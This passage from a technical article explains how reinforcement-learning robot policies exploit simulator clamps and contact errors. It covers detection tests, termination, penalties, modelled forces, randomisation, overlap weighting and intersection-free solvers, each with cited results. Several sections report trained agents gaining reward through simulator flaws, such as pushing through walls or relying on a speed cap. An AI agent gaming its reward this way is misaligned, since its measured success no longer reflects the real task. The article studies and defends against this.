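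Successful robots are a biased sample, though, because researchers publish the policies that worked, often after several rounds of repairs like the knee penalty. They also rarely report how often a policy reached a clamp in simulation. Nobody seems to have trained two policies in simulators that differ by a single state clamp and then run both on the same robot. In the closest studies, Tao and colleagues changed an action limit but compared the versions only in simulation, while Zhou and colleagues repaired a contact error in RoboTwin but tested policies that had already finished training. The repair brought RoboTwin's ranking of those policies closer to their ranking on a real robot.

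## How can clamp exploits be found and removed?

An engineer can find most clamp exploits by comparing how often each correction acts before and after training. Published work rarely includes these counts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling multi-fingered robot hands. Where researchers reported how deep a hand sank into the object it held, they measured it on a planned grasp or motion, not on the motion the trained policy produced.

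### Six tests for an exploit

The cart from section 2 has a motor force of up to 20 newtons and a speed cap of 2 metres per second. Its trained policy holds full throttle for 5 seconds, then brakes for 1 second to stop at a mark 10 metres away. With a time step of 10 milliseconds, the tests give these results:

| Test | Result on the capped cart |
|---|---|
| Log every clamped step | The cap acts on 400 of 600 steps |
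| Compare with a random policy | A policy that picks full forward or full reverse at random reaches the cap in about one episode in 10,000 |
| Audit momentum and energy | 0.2 kg·m/s and 0.4 joules vanish at each capped step |
| Replay the same commands without the cap | After 6 seconds the cart is at 34 metres, still moving at 8 metres per second |
| Rerun the policy in an engine without the cap | The cart stops 8 metres past the mark |
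| Rerun the policy with half the time step | Nothing changes; the cap acts on 800 of 1,200 steps |

The log should record how much each correction changed the state, including corrections made by code outside the physics engine. Zhou and colleagues found that scripts in RoboCasa, a robot benchmark, set the position of a door joint between physics steps. MuJoCo counts its warnings by type but clears the counts at every reset, so a program that reads them only at the end of an episode can miss a numerical failure.

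Counting clamped steps takes almost no time, but recording everything is slow. SimuGuard, the auditing tool from section 3, adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing time to each physics step in one simulator. For training runs with billions of steps, it makes more sense to count clamped steps throughout and record only a sample of episodes in full.

A count that rises during training shows that the policy has moved towards the clamp, but not that it gains anything there. The audit helps determine whether it does. Energy that appears without any work is always an error, though missing energy may have gone into friction. MuJoCo can also compute the force needed to produce a given acceleration, and its manual suggests using any unexplained force to measure how badly a motion violates physics. For the capped cart, the unexplained force would be 20 newtons backwards.

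This check works only if the engineer calculates the acceleration from the velocities after the clamp, because the acceleration the engine computed before the clamp would match the motor's force exactly. MuJoCo's calculation also counts the engine's contact forces as legitimate, so it won't flag a soft contact that pushes two overlapping bodies apart, but an energy audit can.

A replay keeps the commands fixed, so any difference in the outcome comes from the changed parameter. This is easy in MuJoCo because a program can copy the full state just before a clamp acts, then continue one copy with the clamp and one without. Objects that the engine has put to sleep need a more complete copy. In PhysX, the program has to replay from the first step. Even so, Zhou and colleagues change the setting only shortly before the suspicious event, because changing it from the start also altered outcomes that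 contact errors had not caused.

Halving the time step would expose the twitching swimmers and the vibrating soft robots, which gained their energy from long steps, but it doesn't expose the speed cap, because the cap has the same value at any step length. Testing in a second engine can expose either kind of error, but the engines differ in so many other ways that a lower score doesn't identify the cause.

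Automatic flags also need a human check. Engineers who reviewed SimuGuard's flags agreed with 37 of 40 on the can task, but on two other benchmarks, only 26% (RoboLab) and 30% (RoboDojo) of the flags they checked were real errors. On RoboDojo, ignoring shallow contacts raised the share of flags that were real errors to 65% and kept 71% of the real errors.

### Ending the episode at the bound

If the episode ends when a clamp acts, the agent collects no reward from the corrected state onwards. The cart's agent would then ease off the throttle to keep the cart's speed just below 2 metres per second. That policy would also stop a cart without a speed cap at the mark.

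However, strict termination can prevent learning. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 limits on quantities such as joint torque, joint speed and the force on each foot. Two versions with strict termination earned no reward. The researchers explain that an agent stopped as soon as it breaks a limit never sees what follows, so it can't learn how to get back within the limit.

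Their method instead ends the agent's future reward with a probability that grows with the violation:

δ = max over i of p_i · min(c_i / c_i^max, 1),

where c_i is the amount by which the step exceeds limit i, c_i^max is a running average of the largest recent violations, and p_i is the highest probability allowed for that limit. The simulation itself carries on, but the learning method multiplies the reward from that step onwards by 1 − δ. For most limits, p_i rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. For collisions of the body or knees and for hard foot impacts, it is 1 from the start.

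With 1 point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that never breaks a limit can expect 100 points. One violation with δ = 0.05 reduces the future reward by 5%, but a violation of that size at every step reduces the total to about 16 points. If δ is 0.25 at every step, the total is about 3 points. The agent can therefore explore beyond a limit early in training, but it is better off not staying there.

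In simulation on flat ground, averaged over four training runs per method, this method earned 682.9 points and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time. A method that adds penalties for violations to the training objective earned 593.2 points and exceeded a limit 8% of the time. Policies trained with this paper's method also climbed stairs on the real robot. The limits were on motors and contacts rather than simulator clamps, but the same formula would work with c_i as the size of a clamp's correction.

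Termination also fails if ending the episode early increases the agent's total reward, as it does when every step has a negative reward. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the same method, adds 0.5 to the reward at every step and sets the result to zero if it is still negative. This removes the incentive to end the episode, but the reward no longer distinguishes a bad step from a worse one when both score zero. Termination also wastes time if the real machine could safely go beyond the bound, since an uncapped cart can reach its target sooner.

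### Penalising contact with the bound

Penalizing each correction lets the agent keep learning after it hits the bound. On level ground, even a tiny penalty would be enough for the cart, because it can ease off the throttle at 2 metres per second without losing time.

As with the battery penalties in section 2, the penalty for deleted energy works only if it exceeds what the agent would lose by behaving properly. On the slope from that section, the cap deletes about 1,940 joules during the 20-metre descent. If the agent loses 1 point per 100 joules of braking and half a point per 100 joules deleted, it loses about 10 points by letting the cap slow it down, compared with about 19 by using the brakes.

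Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) reduced this tuning in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* by expressing engineering limits as constraints, each in its own physical units. They trained walking controllers for several legged robots with only one reward coefficient to adjust.

A penalty can also discourage an agent before it has learned the task. *HydroShear* (2026) trains a robot with soft touch sensors in two stages. The first stage has no penalty for contact force, so that the policy finds the most efficient solution. The second adds the penalty to make the policy less aggressive and keep the sensors from tearing. The agent may learn to exploit the simulator's contacts in the first stage, so the engineer should check that it no longer does so after the second.

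### Replacing the clamp with a modelled force

The designer can remove the speed cap and give the motor a force that falls as the cart speeds up, for example

F = 20 · (1 − v/2) newtons.

The cart's speed then gradually approaches 2 metres per second. In 5 seconds of full throttle, the cart covers 8 metres instead of 9, and no momentum vanishes. On a downhill slope, gravity can push it past 2 metres per second, so the agent has to learn to brake.

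This is usually the best remedy when the hardware has such a limit, as the example of the sprinting robot in section 7 suggests. But somebody has to measure the motor, and a simple formula may not fit it well. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), successful work on walking robots commonly replaces such formulas with models learned from data and varies the motor's limits during training.

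A force that only keeps the simulation stable isn't an improvement. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained a robot arm to insert pegs, gears and plugs. At first, the real arm stopped well short of its targets. Part of the solution was to remove the simulator's arbitrary friction and damping, which designers often add for stability without measuring anything.

The usual objection to simulating contacts more accurately is that it slows the simulation. Tang and colleagues note that accurate simulation of complicated parts can require 1,000 to 10,000 contact points per pair of bodies. *Play2Perfect* (2026) trains a robot hand in 24,576 parallel simulations on one graphics processor, but uses only half as many for assembly tasks because their contacts need more memory.

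Better geometry can sometimes improve both. MuJoCo wraps each solid shape in a convex hull, which would fill in a hole, so a part with a hole must be built from several convex pieces. Tools that split the part automatically often leave material inside the hole. In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026) built a generator that starts from the hole's outline and arranges the pieces around it, so the only error is a little extra room at the corners.

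In one test, a centred peg fell cleanly through a hole generated by the tool, but it stopped or jammed with the default settings of three other methods. On an ordinary processor, simulating the generated parts was about ten times faster than using MuJoCo's own signed-distance method and at least as accurate. MuJoCo's method finds contacts from each point's distance to a surface. A policy trained with these parts in 12,288 parallel simulations inserted real pegs in 173 of 237 trials, without a camera or force sensor. The tool covers only flat outlines, gears and threads, and its developers ran the comparison themselves.

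*ConCent* (2026) saves computing time by applying full collision physics only to the contacts that a human demonstration shows are needed for the task, and replacing the others with a penalty based on distance.

### Varying the bound between episodes

If the cap changes from episode to episode, a policy can't rely on one value. Suppose the simulator draws the cart's cap at random between 2 and 10 metres per second. A cart that accelerates for half the distance and brakes for the other half reaches about 4.5 metres per second, so in roughly 70% of episodes the cap would never affect it. A cart that held full throttle for 9 metres would usually overshoot the mark. The better policy reads the current speed v and starts braking when the stopping distance, v²/2b, equals the remaining distance, which works with any cap or none.

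If the speed cap is varied during training, its range must include values that the agent can't reach. If the cap varied only between 1.5 and 2 metres per second, the agent could still rely on it for braking on a slope in every episode. No study seems to have tested this remedy on a state clamp, and the evidence from varying friction, weight and motor strength is indirect.

Tang and colleagues warn that varying the dynamics can take a lot of extra training and may reduce precision, which matters when a peg has half a millimetre of clearance. They chose not to do so in IndustReal because they already knew their robot's dynamics well.

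### Discounting unreliable experience

A program can also give less weight to experience from states where the simulator is known to be wrong. Tang and colleagues introduced a version of this for overlapping bodies, called a simulation-aware policy update. They cite earlier evidence that an agent can exploit inaccurate collisions to raise its reward.

In each episode, the program samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg, checks how far any of them lie inside the walls of the hole, and keeps the greatest depth d. If d exceeds 1 millimetre, the learning method ignores the episode's return. Otherwise it multiplies the return by

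1 − tanh(d/ε),

where ε sets how quickly the weight falls. With ε at 1 millimetre, for example, an overlap of 0.1 millimetres keeps 90% of the return and one of 0.5 millimetres keeps 54%.

The researchers compared four versions on peg insertion, running 5,000 simulated trials of each. They made two counts of successes, one limited to episodes with overlaps below 0.5 millimetres and one that allowed any overlap.

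| Version | Success rate in simulation |
|---|---|
| Ignore overlaps | Never above 40% |
| Discard deep overlaps only | Never above 40% |
| Reduce the weight of all overlaps only | Never above 40% |
| Discard deep overlaps and reduce the weight of the rest | 84.9% to 87.6% |

The improvement is large but hard to interpret. Neither half of the method achieved much alone, and Tang and colleagues don't explain why the combination did. If the first version's agents had learned to push pegs through the walls, they should have scored well on the loose count, but they didn't. The experiment therefore shows that the method helps an agent learn to insert pegs, but it doesn't show that the method removed an exploit. In real trials of pegs, gears and plugs, the robot completed 100 of 120 insertions, but the researchers ran no hardware trials of a version without the overlap check.

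*AutoMate* (2024), a successor that covers 100 pairs of parts, applies the weight at every time step instead of once per episode. This lets the agent keep the reward for the good steps in an episode. But the published formula does not weight the success bonus, so an agent that reached the goal through a wall could apparently still collect it.

AutoMate also shows that this remedy doesn't make assembly easy in general. A reimplementation of IndustReal, including the weighting, succeeded in an average of 38% of simulated trials across the 100 pairs. Adding a reward for imitating reversed disassembly motions raised the average to 81.5%.

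The method also discards data, which becomes a problem if most episodes contain a deep overlap. It needs positive returns, because multiplying a negative return by a small weight brings it closer to zero and so rewards the overlap. An engineer could replace d with the size of a state clamp's correction, although nobody seems to have published a test of this.

### Solvers that rule out intersections

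Some solvers prevent overlaps instead of correcting them. Rigid IPC, which Zachary Ferguson and colleagues published in 2021, keeps its guarantee against intersections by adding an energy barrier when the gap d between two surfaces falls below a small distance D:

b(d) = −(d − D)² · ln(d/D).

The barrier is zero at d = D and grows without limit as the gap closes. In each step, the solver searches for the motion that minimises total energy, including the barrier. It also checks the whole path of each proposed movement and shortens any movement that would make surfaces cross. Because the bodies never overlap, a collision correction has no penetration to turn into speed.

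This takes much more computation than resolving contacts once they occur. Play2Perfect's training runs nearly 3 million physics steps per simulated second across all its parallel simulations. If each step took a millisecond and they ran one after another, simulating one second would take 49 minutes. Parallel hardware greatly reduces that time, but no published figures seem to show Rigid IPC running at this scale.

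Intersection-free solvers do not yet seem to be a routine choice for training in 2026. Play2Perfect uses NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, Bronars and colleagues use MuJoCo, and the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues audited run on PhysX or MuJoCo, neither of which guarantees that objects will not intersect. A more realistic use for them is to check a few hundred episodes of a finished policy.

The guarantee also depends on a valid starting state. AutoMate reports that most of the parts in its source library overlapped when assembled, which made them unusable in simulators that forbid penetration. The surfaces had to be moved apart until there was a gap of half a millimetre on each side.

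### An order of work

The cheapest repairs come first because they require no training:

1. Check the reward and the starting scene. The reward should depend on what actually changed, not on what the agent requested. Objects shouldn't start inside the floor or the table, as they did in 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states that Zhou and colleagues checked in a benchmark called LIBERO. Badly chosen joint settings, like those that made Pham's drawers bounce back, are also worth fixing at this stage.
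2. Add the counters before the first training run, and record how often a random policy triggers each correction.
3. Train a policy, then compare the counts. If a correction has become common, replay some of those episodes with it changed. A clamp that rarely acts, or whose removal makes no difference to the results, can stay.
4. If the clamp does matter, find out whether the hardware has the same limit. If so, model the force behind it. If not, move the bound out of the agent's reach where the simulation stays stable, or end future reward there with a gradually rising probability.
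5. For tight-fitting parts, repair the geometry before adding penalties or limits. Correcting the cause worked better than either clamp in the can experiments, and leaving the depenetration limit on throughout made one task much harder. Weighting by overlap depth is worth trying if deep overlaps remain.
6. Train again and repeat the counts, since the new policy may have found a different correction. Then test it in a second engine and, at low speed, on the real machine.

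Policies will probably still lose some performance when they move from simulation to a real robot. *SPARR* (2026) reports that assembly policies trained in simulation typically succeed up to about 80% of the time in the real world, and it trains a second policy on the real robot to correct the first one's commands. No simulator overwrites the state during this training, but the second policy's mistakes can damage the robot or the parts.
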